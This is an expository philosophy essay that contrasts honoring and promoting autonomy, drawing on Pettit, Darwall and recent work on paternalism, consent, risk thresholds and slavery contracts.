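# Honoring human autonomy and promoting it: two readings of respect for a person's choices

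## The difference between honoring a value and promoting it

Autonomy means running your own life by your own judgment. Doctors, lawyers and governments appeal to it when they explain why a decision belongs to the patient, the client or the citizen. Few people deny that autonomy deserves respect, but they disagree about how to respect it. On one reading, which philosophers call honoring a value, you respect autonomy by not coercing, deceiving or overruling anyone yourself. On the other, called promoting a value, you respect autonomy by acting so that people in general run their own lives as fully as possible, whoever's conduct brings this about. The two readings usually lead to the same conduct, but they conflict when overriding one person's choice would protect the choices of others.

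### Three parts of autonomy

The word "autonomy" once applied only to states, which claimed a right to administer their own affairs. In English it has also applied to individuals since the nineteenth century. The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguishes several senses of it in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (2006). A person has personal autonomy when she guides her conduct by the values she cherishes most, moral autonomy when she chooses by her own moral convictions, and rational autonomy when she acts on what she believes to be the strongest reasons. For each kind, Darwall separates having the capacity from exercising it successfully. He also describes a different kind of autonomy, which is a claim on other people. A person with this claim has the authority to demand, within certain limits, that others leave her choices to her.

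Autonomy has three parts: a capacity, its exercise, and the standing to decide. Take a patient whose surgeon recommends an operation. She has the capacity if she can understand what the surgeon tells her and weigh it against what she cares about. A high fever may take that capacity away for a few days. She exercises it when she weighs the advice and decides. She could have the full capacity without exercising it, for example by letting her brother decide everything. Her standing is her authority to tell the surgeon that the decision is hers and that he must stop pressing her. He owes it to her to stop even if he is right about the operation.

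One act can serve one part of a person's autonomy and damage another. A surgeon who tricks a patient into an operation that cures her confusion strengthens her capacity to run her life but ignores her standing to run it. He also commits a violation, which means coercing, deceiving, manipulating or overruling someone in a matter that is theirs to decide.

### Pettit's definitions

The terms "honoring" and "promoting" became common largely through the philosopher Philip Pettit's 1991 chapter "Consequentialism" in *A Companion to Ethics*, edited by Singer (1993). Pettit writes that every moral theory has two components: a view of which properties are valuable, such as happiness, liberty, or compliance with natural law, and a view of how agents should respond to whatever is valuable. Honoring and promoting are rival views of how to respond, so two people can agree about what matters and still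 disagree about how to act on it.

Pettit illustrates this with someone who decides that people's understanding of the history of their species and their universe matters above all. If he honors that value, he devotes himself to study. If he promotes it, he may spend most of his time on campaigning and politics to help many others understand. He would then study only in the hours he cannot put to better use. Pettit also imagines a liberal government facing a movement that wants to return to authoritarian religious rule and has a real chance of succeeding. A government that honors liberty lets the movement organize, because people are free to form whatever associations they like. A government that promotes liberty may ban it, because the ban takes away some liberty now but prevents the loss of much more.

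Pettit defines consequentialism as the view that the proper response to every value is to promote it, and that agents should honor a value only so far as doing so helps to promote it. Non-consequentialists hold that agents should honor at least some values whether or not doing so promotes them. Consequentialists need not promote happiness in particular. Utilitarians, who value only happiness, are one kind of consequentialist, but a person who valued only autonomy could be a consequentialist too.

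Nine years later, in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000), Pettit restated the distinction and replaced "honoring" a value with "instantiating" a pattern. To instantiate honesty is to be honest in your own conduct. The new word doesn't suggest reverence, and it makes the structure of the view easier to see. The non-consequentialist asks each agent to follow the pattern in her own behavior, even if perverse circumstances mean that the world as a whole then contains less of it. In a footnote, Pettit also withdrew half of an earlier claim. In 1991 he had held that an agent could honor or promote any value, but by 2000 he doubted that every value one might promote is also a pattern one can instantiate in one's own life. He still assumed that whatever one can honor one can also promote, which is the assumption that bears on autonomy.

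Pettit's clearest illustration is a pair of pacifists who value only non-violence. One holds that agents should be non-violent themselves, even if the result is more violence overall, so she never fights. The other holds that agents should bring about as much non-violence as they can, so he would wage a war to end all wars. Pettit's historical examples are the Quakers for the first view and Bertrand Russell for the second. Both opposed the First World War, and an observer in 1916 might have thought they held the same view, but they disagreed about the Second.

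### One interference either way

Darwall applies the same structure to autonomy. Suppose you could interfere with A's autonomy, and that seeing you do so would shock B into giving up his plan to interfere with C in the same way. Whether you interfere or hold back, there is exactly one interference, with A in the first case and with C in the second.

An agent who wants only to promote autonomy therefore has no reason to prefer either option, since both outcomes contain equal amounts of what she values. An agent who honors autonomy refrains from interfering with A, because that violation would be her own, while B's interference with C would be B's. Darwall makes the amounts of autonomy equal so that the options differ only in who commits the violation.

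The tie depends on Darwall's stipulation that the spectacle would stop B. Suppose instead that it would stop him with probability p, and that otherwise he is certain to go ahead. If you interfere, the expected number of interferences is 1 + (1 − p); if you refrain, it is 1. So if there is any doubt that the spectacle would stop B, the promoter also refrains, and the two agents act alike again. If B has five intended victims instead of one, and the spectacle is reliable enough, the promoter has reason to interfere.

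Philosophers explain the difference between the two agents by distinguishing two kinds of reason. An agent-neutral reason is the same for everyone. If someone is about to interfere with a person's autonomy, anybody who could prevent it has a reason to do so, and that reason is as strong for A as for C. An agent-relative reason refers to the agent who has it, as in "that I would be interfering with her." In Darwall's case, the agent-neutral reasons balance because there is one interference on each side, but nothing offsets the agent-relative reason. Darwall states the contrast as two commands: "Respect the autonomy (of others)" and "Bring it about that the autonomy of people is respected."

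Different people can have agent-relative reasons of the same form. B, like you, has a reason not to interfere with C, since he would be the one interfering, but a reason of this form does not require you to stop him at A's expense. In Pettit's terms, I have an agent-relative reason to instantiate the pattern in my life and you have one to instantiate it in yours, but neither of us need have an agent-neutral reason to want it instantiated generally. The contrast between honoring and promoting may not be as deep as it looks, since Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, treats honoring respect as promoting the agent's own delivery of it.

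Writers use the labels in other ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for action* (2011) warns that some of these are incompatible. In one common use, "agent-relative" describes a reason that depends on the agent's own preferences. Darwall instead calls a reason agent-relative if it can't be stated without mentioning the agent as the agent. By this test, "that it would relieve pain he caused" is agent-relative whatever the agent prefers.

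### The two readings as choice rules

We can write each reading as a rule for choosing among the acts available to an agent. Let V be the value, here autonomy.

- **Promoting:** choose the act from which you expect the most V.
- **Honoring:** strike out every act that is itself a violation, and choose among the acts that remain.

Pettit's 1991 chapter gives content to "expect" in the promoting rule. An agent cannot settle everything that will follow from her act, so each act comes with several possible outcomes, which Pettit calls prognoses. She scores each outcome for how much V it contains, multiplies the score by the probability of that outcome given the act, and adds up the products:

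E[V | act] = Σ P(outcome | act) × V(outcome)

Pettit calls the act with the highest total the "best gamble" with the value. In his example, one option has a fifty percent chance of saving one hundred people and the other is certain to save forty. The totals are 0.5 × 100 = 50 and 1 × 40 = 40, so, other things being equal, the rule favors the gamble. In 1991 he left open whose probabilities to use. By 2024 he had settled on those that are rational for the agent to hold given her evidence, which makes a well-judged gamble the right choice even if it fails.

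The honoring rule, by contrast, involves no sum. It rules out certain acts, and nothing B does afterwards can make them permissible. It does not rank the acts that remain, so an honorer needs other grounds for choosing among them, and these may include promotion. A teacher who refuses to manipulate her students can still choose the honest lesson most likely to make them think for themselves. Pettit himself points out that non-consequentialists agree that agents should promote some values, such as economic prosperity and the safety of nuclear installations. Someone who honors a value can care how much of it there is without being willing to do whatever would bring about the most of it.

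The rule as written applies to each act separately, which is stricter than it needs to be. In his 2000 paper, Pettit distinguishes a demand on the agent at each moment from a demand on the agent over time. If a man can see that telling one lie today would keep him from having to tell three worse lies next month, the demand at each moment still forbids today's lie. The demand over time may permit it, because he would tell fewer lies over his whole life. Pettit takes the over-time version as his standard case. The choice between the two versions makes no difference in Darwall's example, because two different people would commit the interferences.

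Uncertainty is a bigger problem for the honoring rule. To avoid acts that violate a value, an agent has to know which acts those are, and Pettit objects that non-consequentialists have not said what she should do when she cannot tell. He concedes that she usually can tell with values like respect and loyalty, and that the problem arises mainly with values like happiness. That seems right for coercion but more doubtful for manipulation. Someone who softens her voice while advising a grieving friend may not know whether she is comforting him or manipulating him. An honorer needs some view about how much risk of a violation is too much, and the rule does not provide one.

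### Four distinctions that are easy to confuse with this one

Honoring a value often takes action, and someone promoting a value often does best by doing nothing. Darwall's case can suggest the opposite, because in it the honorer refrains and the person who acts commits the violation. But a person who honors promises has to do what she promised, and a lawyer who doesn't mention a clause that will bind her client may deceive him by her silence. If interfering with A would encourage B to interfere with others, someone who wants to minimize interference leaves A alone. The distinction between honoring and promoting concerns whether it matters in itself that the violation would be the agent's own, while the distinction between acts and omissions concerns how she brings something about.

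Promotion is a criterion of what makes an act right, and it leaves open which decision procedure, or method of deciding, an agent should use. A promoter therefore need not calculate the consequences of every act, and the difference between honoring and promoting is not simply one between following rules and calculating. Consequentialists have drawn this distinction between criterion and procedure since the nineteenth century, when F. H. Bradley charged that their view would encourage "an incessant practical casuistry". The jurist John Austin remarked that no sound utilitarian ever thought a lover should kiss his mistress "with an eye to a common weal." The kiss may well add to the general happiness, but only if the lover is not thinking about that.

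The same can hold for autonomy. Pettit imagines a father who lets his teenage daughter choose her own clothes to promote her sense of independence. If he reviews the policy every morning and steps in when the results disappoint him, she will notice, and her sense of independence will suffer. He does better to adopt the rule and stop checking. Pettit gives two further reasons for someone promoting a value to limit their calculations. People reason badly in the heat of a decision, and some useful traits can't be monitored once they take hold. The handbook chapter *Deontology* cites Peter Railton's term "subjective consequentialism" for the view that one *should* calculate each time, as opposed to "objective" consequentialism, which only states what makes acts right.

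A person who honors a value doesn't have to follow rules. W. D. Ross, who opposed utilitarianism, thought that a good agent sees directly which features of a situation matter and rarely needs to reason from a principle. A father who lets his daughter choose her clothes because this promotes her autonomy and a father who does so because he thinks the choice is hers may behave identically for years. They differ in why they follow the rule, and so in what would give them a reason to break it.

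Someone can honor a value without treating it as absolute. Ross's theory, as Jonathan Dancy describes it in Singer's volume, consists of duties that each count and can each give way. In Dancy's example, a couple is already late for a party and one of them is wearing the wrong thing. The other can lie, tell the truth and make them later still, or tell the truth and add that there is no time to change. Dishonesty counts against the first option, lateness and distress count against the others, and the speaker has to judge which matters most. Darwall likewise allows that one can read "do not interfere" as a reason with some weight, which stronger reasons may defeat. A constraint, meaning a limit on what an agent may herself do even when breaking it would have better results, can therefore have a threshold, an amount of good at stake above which it gives way. We cannot learn from Darwall's case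 of A, B and C where the threshold lies, because the totals are tied and even a very weak agent-relative reason would settle the matter. The promoter's rule, by contrast, has no exceptions, since she must always choose the best gamble.

A reason that mentions "me" need not be selfish, though Pettit encourages that suspicion when he sums up the non-consequentialist's attitude as a wish to keep one's hands clean. Some people who refuse to do wrong for a good cause are no doubt protecting their self-image, but the reason itself does not require that motive. Darwall's list of agent-relative reasons includes the reason that an act would relieve *someone else's* pain, which has to mention the agent to say whose pain it leaves out and is plainly not egoistic. When the patient's surgeon decides against deceiving her, his reason is that he would be the deceiver, but he may be thinking only of her.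 Promoting can also be entirely self-regarding. People promote their own health, income and status, and Pettit uses those pursuits as his model of how a rational agent responds to a good.

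## What honoring a person's autonomy requires

An agent who honors autonomy rules out every act that would violate it. She therefore has to know which acts violate autonomy and what, if anything, can excuse a violation. Both depend on why it is wrong to overrule people.

### Autonomy as a claim

One explanation is that a person benefits from running her own life. Darwall calls this autonomy as benefit. For a follower of Jeremy Bentham, who counted only pleasure as good in itself, the benefit is indirect, because people are often the best judges of what will please them. John Stuart Mill seems to have held that running one's own life is itself part of happiness. On either view, what matters in the end is how well her life goes, so overruling her would be justified if it improved the rest of her life enough.

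Darwall thinks this leaves out a different kind of value, which he illustrates by comparing young children with grown ones. Parents may give a small daughter's protests against healthy food little or no weight in themselves, although they should consider how unpleasant the meal will be for her and how insisting will affect her in the long run. But if she is middle-aged and has returned to her parents' home, her own wishes should decide what she eats. Darwall thinks it would be objectionable for her parents even to urge her, over her protests, to eat her broccoli.

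Someone who sees autonomy as a benefit can explain part of this, since an adult needs room for her own decisions more than a toddler does. Darwall therefore supposes that the parents have weighed her need for independence against the value of green vegetables and concluded that she will be better off if they nag her into eating them. He thinks they would almost certainly be wrong, but even if they were right, their reasoning would contain "one or two thoughts too many." They are working out what would be best for her when she has the authority to tell them that the decision is hers.

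A critic could reply that our reaction to the case comes from experience of parents who nag and are wrong, and that we still react this way when told to assume the parents succeed. But we react similarly when the benefit is plain. In *Paternalism as Punishment*, Birks (2020) imagines secretly hypnotizing a political philosopher so that he becomes a professional tap dancer, with a very happy and successful career. Birks suggests that such interference may harm someone in one respect without his noticing. On Darwall's account, the dancer also has a complaint that does not depend on harm, because someone else decided how he would spend his life.

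Darwall draws on the legal philosopher Seanna Shiffrin, who argues that the worst feature of paternalism is that the paternalist puts his own judgment in place of another person's, as if he were her trustee, and so fails to respect her as an equal. Shiffrin considers this worse than restricting the person's freedom for her own good. The essay *Identity Threat* applies Shiffrin's idea to a case in which Tina thinks Ursula is a poor judge of where to study and takes part of the choice away from her. Ursula can admit that Tina knows more about education and still resent what Tina did, because that knowledge does not entitle Tina to guide Ursula's choices about her own life.

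### Which acts are violations

Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, describes two common accounts of when one person interferes with another. On the first, one person removes some of the other's options, as a government does when it bans a drug. This doesn't cover a doctor who gives blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids transfusions, because an unconscious patient is not choosing among options. On the second, one person substitutes his judgment for the other's. This covers the transfusion but may not cover someone who removes a few marginal options and lets the other person choose among the rest. Grill suggests we could count an act as interference if it meets either description. Deception fits the second best, because a doctor who lies about a drug's side effects leaves every option open but largely makes the patient's choice himself.

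Both definitions also need to specify that an act is a violation only if the matter was the person's to decide. The middle-aged daughter might also want to decide what her parents eat, but they do her no wrong by ignoring her. Philosophers often define a person's own matters as a private sphere of conduct that affects only her and others who consent, but Grill points out that almost any part of a life has some effect on people who have not consented. He calls the problem of drawing the boundary "largely an unsolved puzzle." An honorer often does not need a complete answer, since the daughter's own diet and a patient's operation fall inside any plausible boundary. In disputed cases, though, the honorer cannot tell whether an act is a violation until she has settled who should decide.

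Whether milder ways of influencing people violate their autonomy is a question of degree. Mill had no objection to reasoned argument, and the parents may presumably tell their daughter once that vegetables are good for her. They go wrong when they carry on after she has told them to stop. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend arranging choices so that people tend to pick what is good for them, such as by setting a helpful default for retirement savings. It is hard to call a helpful default a violation, because people often have no preference until they see how the options are presented, and someone has to present them somehow. Attaching burdens to the options a planner dislikes is more doubtful, since Grill sees no clear line between imposing a burden and preventing the choice.

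### How consent changes an act

A surgeon who removes an organ from a willing patient commits no violation, not even a justified one. The claim account easily explains why: a patient who has authority over her body can let someone else act on it. Grill adds that the consent must be voluntary. It need not be in words, and in some circumstances silence is enough. What she would have agreed to if asked is not strictly consent, but it may be the best guide available when she is unconscious and has left no instructions.

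Consent given in advance is harder to honor, because the person may later change her mind. Researchers let their subjects withdraw at any time, which treats the latest decision as the one that counts. But Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without wrecking the ship, told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he later begged to be released. The sailors honored his autonomy by keeping him tied up, because he had foreseen the conflict and told them which instruction to follow. Grill considers it an open question when, and for how long, people may bind their future selves with others' help. Without an instruction like Odysseus's, someone trying to honor a person's autonomy has little reason to follow what she said last year over what she says now.

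A refusal may also be involuntary. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg thought it permissible to restrain people for their own good when their choices are not voluntary enough, a position he called soft paternalism. Someone who holds a drunk friend back from the edge of a platform need not be overruling his judgment. But if an agent were free to treat every foolish choice as involuntary, this exception could eliminate the constraint. The agent has to judge whether the person understands her situation and is making up her own mind, and he cannot use his disagreement with her as the test.

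### Whether an honorer owes people information

*Paternalism and Exclusion* (van Oosterum, 2024) sets out the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's widely used definition of paternalism in three conditions. A person acts paternalistically toward someone when he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because it will improve her welfare or promote her interests, values or good. The first condition covers omissions as well as acts, so a person who withholds information may meet it. Whether he does can depend on whether she had a right to the information. In that case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the concept of paternalism is not purely descriptive, because we have to settle a moral question before applying it.

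At least two kinds of silence seem to violate a person's autonomy. A surgeon who relies on a patient's consent has to tell her what she is agreeing to, because otherwise she has not authorized the operation. And if someone keeps a fact from her because he expects her to decide badly once she knows it, he has put his judgment in place of hers, as Shiffrin describes. A surgeon who doesn't think to mention a new treatment for her back has done neither. So honoring autonomy sometimes requires positive acts, but it doesn't require telling people every fact that would help them decide. Someone who sought out people to inform, so that more of them could run their own lives well, would be promoting autonomy.

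### Outweighing a person's good or excluding it

Suppose a friend asks to borrow money, and you are sure he will spend it in a way that leaves him worse off. The money is yours, and refusing would not coerce or deceive him. The philosopher David Enoch thinks you may still wrong him if you refuse *because* the money would be bad for him. On this view, honoring a person's autonomy limits the reasons you may act on.

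The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who used the term "exclusionary reason" for a reason not to act on some other reason. In his example, a banker named Ann has to decide about an investment after an exhausting day. Her tiredness has no bearing on whether the investment is good, but it gives her a reason not to act on her own assessment of it. Raz's idea gives a second explanation of why the parents in the broccoli case should stop. On the first, the daughter's health counts in favor of nagging her, but her authority outweighs it. On the second, her good is excluded, so the parents may not act on it at all once she has told them to stop.

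Van Oosterum separates two versions of the exclusion view. Enoch and Daniel Groll hold that autonomy excludes a person's good as a *motive*. Groll describes a doctor who treats a patient's refusal of an operation as one more piece of evidence about what would be good for her. The patient may well be annoyed, since she meant her refusal to settle the matter. Jonathan Parry holds that autonomy excludes a person's good as a *justification*. In *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)* (2024), he argues that each person controls the use of her own good much as she controls the use of her body or property, so when she rejects a benefit, others may not use that benefit to justify what they do. According to the summary of his finished paper, LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), people who benefit us without adequately consulting our will are trespassing.

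Van Oosterum objects that both versions are too strict. He adapts a case from Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. A competent young man called Tom wants to end his life over a minor disappointment, such as losing a rabbit he had hoped to adopt. Tom knows he will probably change his mind but has no interest in waiting. Enoch and Groll agree with most philosophers that paternalism is usually but not always wrong, and van Oosterum thinks that if it is ever permissible, it is permissible to stop Tom.

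Parry might say that stopping Tom wrongs him but is still the right thing to do, like breaking a promise to meet a friend in order to help the victim of a car accident. Van Oosterum replies that something has to justify stopping Tom, and the obvious candidate is Tom's own good, which Parry has ruled out as a justification. If something else justifies it, the intervention is no longer paternalistic.

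Enoch and Groll face a different problem. If a person's autonomy always excludes her good as a reason for acting, they too must leave Tom alone. If it excludes her good only when her good is not too weighty, they are weighing the two against each other after all, and Raz saw that exclusionary reasons would then no longer be distinctive. Enoch and Groll could instead limit what autonomy excludes, so that it rules out acting for the sake of a person's diet but not her survival. Van Oosterum finds every way of drawing this line arbitrary or counterintuitive. This part of his case is less convincing, since anyone who would stop Tom but not nag the daughter has to draw such a line.

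Van Oosterum proposes weighing a person's good directly against their autonomy, while recognizing that some facts strengthen or weaken either reason. Tom's good counts for a great deal because the rest of his life is at stake, and his autonomy counts for less than usual because the choice does not seem very significant even to him. This gives a plausible verdict about Tom, but it weakens the daughter's position. Her choice about broccoli is not very significant to her either, so if the vegetables would do her enough good, her parents could keep nagging. On Darwall's account, she can tell them to stop without having to show that her choice is important.

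Parry suggested to van Oosterum that one could keep the idea of trespass and drop the idea that a person's good stops justifying anything. Van Oosterum doubts that the result would differ much from other views against paternalism. An honorer can accept this similarity and say that acting for Tom's good against his will wrongs him, but that saving his life justifies it, just as a neighbor may break into a house to put out a fire and still owe the owner an apology. This view keeps the daughter's authority in ordinary cases without requiring anyone to let Tom die.

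### Where a threshold might lie

If we weigh a person's good against her claim, the threshold is the point at which her good outweighs the claim. If we exclude her good completely, no amount of benefit to her reaches the threshold, although harm to others still might.

The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress describe a threshold that doctors could apply when deciding whether to overrule a competent patient. *Respecting living kidney donor autonomy* examines it in connection with doctors who turn away willing donors for the donors' own good. Under this threshold, a doctor may overrule the patient if she faces a serious harm that overruling her would probably prevent, if the expected benefits outweigh the harms, and if no alternative restricts her autonomy less. If the harm did not have to be serious, a doctor could overrule a patient whenever the result was slightly better for her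 and he had no less restrictive option.

Van Oosterum has two doubts about setting a high threshold for the harm a person may do herself. First, if only death meets the threshold, it is hard to see why excruciating pain does not, and if the threshold stays vague, people will disagree about when someone has reached it. Second, he points out that a threshold set by others conflicts with the purpose of the constraint, which was to let the person decide how much pain to accept. The second doubt applies only to harm she would do to herself. She has no authority to accept pain on a stranger's behalf, so a threshold for harm to others does not take away a decision that was hers to make.

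### Violating now to avoid violating later

Someone who honors autonomy might be bound to do so at each moment or only over her life as a whole, a distinction Pettit draws in a note to *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*. Suppose a doctor expects to lie to both Ben and Carla next week, but can avoid that situation by lying to Ann today. He would tell fewer lies over his career if he deceived Ann.

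If autonomy is a claim, this calculation does not justify lying to Ann. She can demand the truth from the doctor, and his expectation that he will treat two other people worse gives her no reason to give up that claim. He can also avoid the later lies by asking a colleague to speak to Ben and Carla or by telling them the truth himself. The case for lying now is stronger if Ann would be the victim of the later lies, since she might prefer one lie to two. But he could not ask her without revealing the lie, and a guess that she would agree is not consent. The claim account therefore favors the stricter rule, which binds the doctor at each moment.

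### Acts that might be violations

An agent often cannot be sure whether an act is a violation, for instance because she cannot tell whether a friend's silence means that he agrees. Suppose she performs one hundred acts, each with a 1 percent chance of being a violation, and that these chances are independent. The chance that none of the acts is a violation is 0.99 multiplied by itself one hundred times:

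P(at least one violation) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.366 = 0.634

So she has about a 63 percent chance of committing at least one violation, and the expected number is 100 × 0.01 = 1. Halving the risk of each act, perhaps by asking people more often what they want, lowers the 63 percent only to about 39 percent. The figure can be very different if the chances are not independent. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that her tone of voice manipulates everyone, and otherwise it manipulates no one. Then the chance of at least one violation is also 1 percent, but she would commit a hundred violations if she committed any.

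An agent who refused every risk of violating someone's autonomy could hardly advise or comfort anyone. She might instead accept any act whose risk is below, say, 5 percent. She would then accept a hundred acts that each carry an independent 1 percent risk. Together these acts have a 63 percent chance of including a violation, and she would refuse a single act with that much risk. If she applies the 5 percent limit to the whole series, each act may carry a risk of only about 0.05 percent. Her answer therefore depends on whether she counts a long conversation as one act or as a hundred remarks.

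The claim account suggests asking who bears the risk. If the hundred acts affect a hundred strangers, each of them faces a 1 percent risk of a violation. If they all affect one friend, he faces a 63 percent risk and has a much stronger complaint than any of the strangers. An agent who cared mainly about not committing violations herself would treat the two cases alike, because her chance of committing one is 63 percent in both.

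An agent whose constraint has a threshold can handle risk another way. Let T be the amount of good that would justify an act sure to violate the constraint, and let p be the chance that a given act violates it. The agent could require the act to do more good than p × T. If T is 100 units, an act with a 1 percent risk has to do more than 1 unit of good. If each of the hundred acts does 2 units, each is permissible, and so is the series, which does 200 units of good with one expected violation. The result is the same whether the acts are judged singly or together. An absolute constraint has no finite T, so someone who holds one has to choose a cutoff and defend it.

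### Birks's objection

Many people who honor autonomy set a much higher threshold for protecting a person from herself than for protecting others from her. Some never allow interference for her own good. Mill wrote that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for exercising power over him against his will, a line quoted in *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*. Birks (2018), in *How wrong is Paternalism?*, argues that autonomy cannot explain this difference.

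One motorcyclist wants to ride without a helmet and is likely to injure his own head, while another wants to race through a crowd and is likely to injure someone else's. The injuries would be equally bad, and stopping either rider would frustrate his own choice. So if preventing the injury is a good enough reason to stop the second rider, it ought to be a good enough reason to stop the first. Birks suggests that the cases differ because it is valuable to hold people responsible for their choices, and the rider without a helmet would himself suffer the consequences of his decision. But he argues that this reason does not always defeat the reasons for protecting the rider's well-being, so paternalism that interferes with autonomy is not always wrong, all things considered.

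The best reply distinguishes exercising autonomy from having the standing to decide. Stopping either rider frustrates his exercise of autonomy, but only the rider without a helmet has the standing to decide. The rider who goes through the crowd has no authority over what happens to other people's heads, so stopping him is not a violation, however autonomously he chose his route. Parry's account supports the same conclusion, since it holds that a person can refuse protection for herself but not on behalf of a pedestrian. In his 2020 article, Birks himself describes the related thought that acting on a low opinion of someone's ability to look after his own interests is especially insulting, perhaps because those interests are legitimately his own domain.

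The reply explains why the two riders differ, but it does not show how strong the first rider's claim is, so Birks may still be right that a grave enough injury would justify stopping him. Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, also defends the appeal to autonomy but accepts that it permits some weak paternalism within strict limits. The reply also relies on a boundary between harm to oneself and harm to others, which Grill thinks nobody has drawn satisfactorily. If the rider without a helmet is injured, his family may have to care for him, and if every such effect counts as harm to others, he can decide very little for himself.

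## What promoting autonomy requires

If the motorcyclist without a helmet injures his brain badly enough, he may never again make an important decision for himself. Someone who honors autonomy can regret this and still say that the risk was his to take. Someone who promotes autonomy may want to stop him because he could lose the autonomy that made his decision worth protecting. Her reason would not depend on how the injury affected his comfort or happiness.

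### Why more autonomy might be better

Hirsch (2023), in *Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents*, claims that if something is valuable, people have reasons to protect and promote it, both in their own lives and in the lives of others. She argues that autonomy is valuable for its own sake, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Steven Wall. In it, an adviser knows all your talents and desires and always wants the best for you. Wall thinks most people would refuse to let this adviser run their lives. If they valued autonomy only as a means to a good life, they would have little reason to refuse, since the adviser would probably secure one more reliably than they could.

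Suppose a stroke takes away a woman's ability to run her life, though she is content and nobody has wronged her. A doctor who could restore that ability with a cheap pill but didn't care whether she got it would be missing something important. Honorers can agree. But if the loss is bad when a stroke causes it, promoters can reply, it seems just as bad when the woman's own refusal of treatment causes it, so why should anyone stand by in the second case? Honorers answer that the loss is just as bad, but the decision is hers.

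Those who think we must promote autonomy can more easily explain what we owe to people who can no longer decide for themselves. Hirsch describes Martha, a 75-year-old with Alzheimer's disease who cannot name the month but cares a great deal about taking part in Alzheimer's research and reacts aggressively when someone stops her. Martha cannot understand the information well enough to give informed consent, and she cannot register for a study or find her way to one, so a right to be left alone is of little use to her. Hirsch thinks that lasting concerns like Martha's are a basic form of autonomy, so the people around her have a duty to help her act on them. Beauchamp and Childress, by contrast, hold that obligations to respect autonomy do not extend to people who cannot act autonomously enough.

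Most of what a promoter does involves no force. The university hospital in Geneva uses comics to explain medical terms to adults with intellectual disabilities. *Why children's research assent matters* (Norberg Wieslander, Godskesen et al., 2026) recommends asking children with cancer to repeat information about a study in their own words, so that researchers can correct misunderstandings. It cites parents' reports that up to a third of school-aged children had no part in deciding to join a randomized trial. An honorer would welcome these measures, but she would have to take them only if she needed someone's consent or was withholding information.

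*Respecting and Promoting Patient Autonomy in Research, End-of-Life Care, and Chronic Illness* treats promoting autonomy as part of a doctor's duty to do patients good. On this view, the conflict is between promoting patients' autonomy and respecting it, whereas bioethicists usually describe a conflict between doing patients good and respecting their autonomy.

### Counting autonomy without ranking lives

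Anyone who wants to promote autonomy has to decide what exactly to increase. Some writers think of an autonomous life as one of constant self-questioning and careful, rational action. A government that promoted autonomy in this sense would favor philosophers over people who are happy to follow tradition. Many liberals would object, because they think the state should not promote any view of what is valuable in life, a position called anti-perfectionism.

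In *Anti-Perfectionisms and Autonomy*, Colburn (2010) argues that a state can promote autonomy and still be anti-perfectionist. He compares different people's views of what is valuable. Anne thinks that only playing Bach's Cello Suites flawlessly matters, while Barbara thinks that what matters is satisfying one's desires. To apply Barbara's view to someone, we need to know what he wants, so her view contains a blank, which Colburn calls a variable. If you want tea, we can't permanently fill in the blank to get "tea is valuable", because that would be false for people who dislike tea, and even for you tea matters only because you want it.

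Carol thinks it is valuable to follow your parents' values. Her view also has a blank, but only a judgment about what is valuable can fill it. Colburn calls a value with this kind of blank second-order, and calls Anne's and Barbara's values first-order. He defines autonomy as deciding for yourself what makes a life valuable and then living by that decision. Autonomy is second-order because your own judgment fills the blank. A state can promote it without ranking cello playing, gardening and prayer. So if anti-perfectionism only forbids the state from promoting first-order values, it is consistent with promoting autonomy.

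An anti-perfectionist may suspect that Colburn has narrowed the principle just enough to permit the state to promote autonomy. Second-order values can be repressive, as Carol's shows, and Colburn imagines someone who thinks it valuable to live as a slave except for one day a year, when one should do as one thinks best. He replies that a state committed to autonomy has ample reason not to promote such values. He also claims, and defends in a separate book, that the only credible motive for anti-perfectionism is an open or tacit commitment to autonomy. That claim is easier to doubt, since a liberal might keep the state out of questions of value simply because citizens disagree about them.

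Under Colburn's definition, a nun who has decided for herself that obedience is the best life counts as autonomous, so the state has no reason to unsettle her. But a state that promotes autonomy still has a reason to overrule a choice that would leave someone unable to live by her own judgment for the next thirty years.

### Selling oneself into slavery

In *On Liberty*, Mill opposes interfering with people for their own good, but he thinks the law should not recognize a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. He argues that we let people dispose of their own lives for the sake of their liberty, and this man would be giving up all future use of his. Gerald Dworkin, in his 1972 essay "Paternalism", takes Mill to be relying on a narrow principle that permits some paternalism, namely that we may restrict a person's freedom to preserve a wider range of freedom for that person. On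 this reading, Mill rejects the contract to promote the man's autonomy.

Dworkin's principle is hard to keep narrow. People also give up many later choices when they enter a monastery, have a child at nineteen or borrow heavily to start a business. Someone who agrees to become a slave gives up nearly all later choices, permanently, so his case is easy for a promoter of autonomy. But she has to compare the amounts of freedom in the other cases too, and the principle doesn't guarantee that she will defer to the person's own decision.

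An honorer can reject the slavery contract for a different reason. If the slave runs away, he no longer agrees to serve, and the police who bring him back will be coercing him. A state can refuse to help his master without ever overruling the slave. This explains why courts should not enforce the contract, but not why anyone should stop a man who wants to serve a master and never changes his mind. A promoter has a reason to stop him, unless, like Colburn, she would count a life of service he has chosen for himself as autonomous.

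A less extreme case is the Ulysses contract, in which a psychiatric patient agrees in advance to compulsory care that she may later resist. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* calls this "self-paternalism" and objects that it requires caregivers to override someone who has changed her mind and probably still has the capacity to decide. Dworkin's principle would support the contract if a short period of compulsion preserved a longer period of freedom. So whether someone who wants to promote autonomy should favor Ulysses contracts depends on how often the care works.

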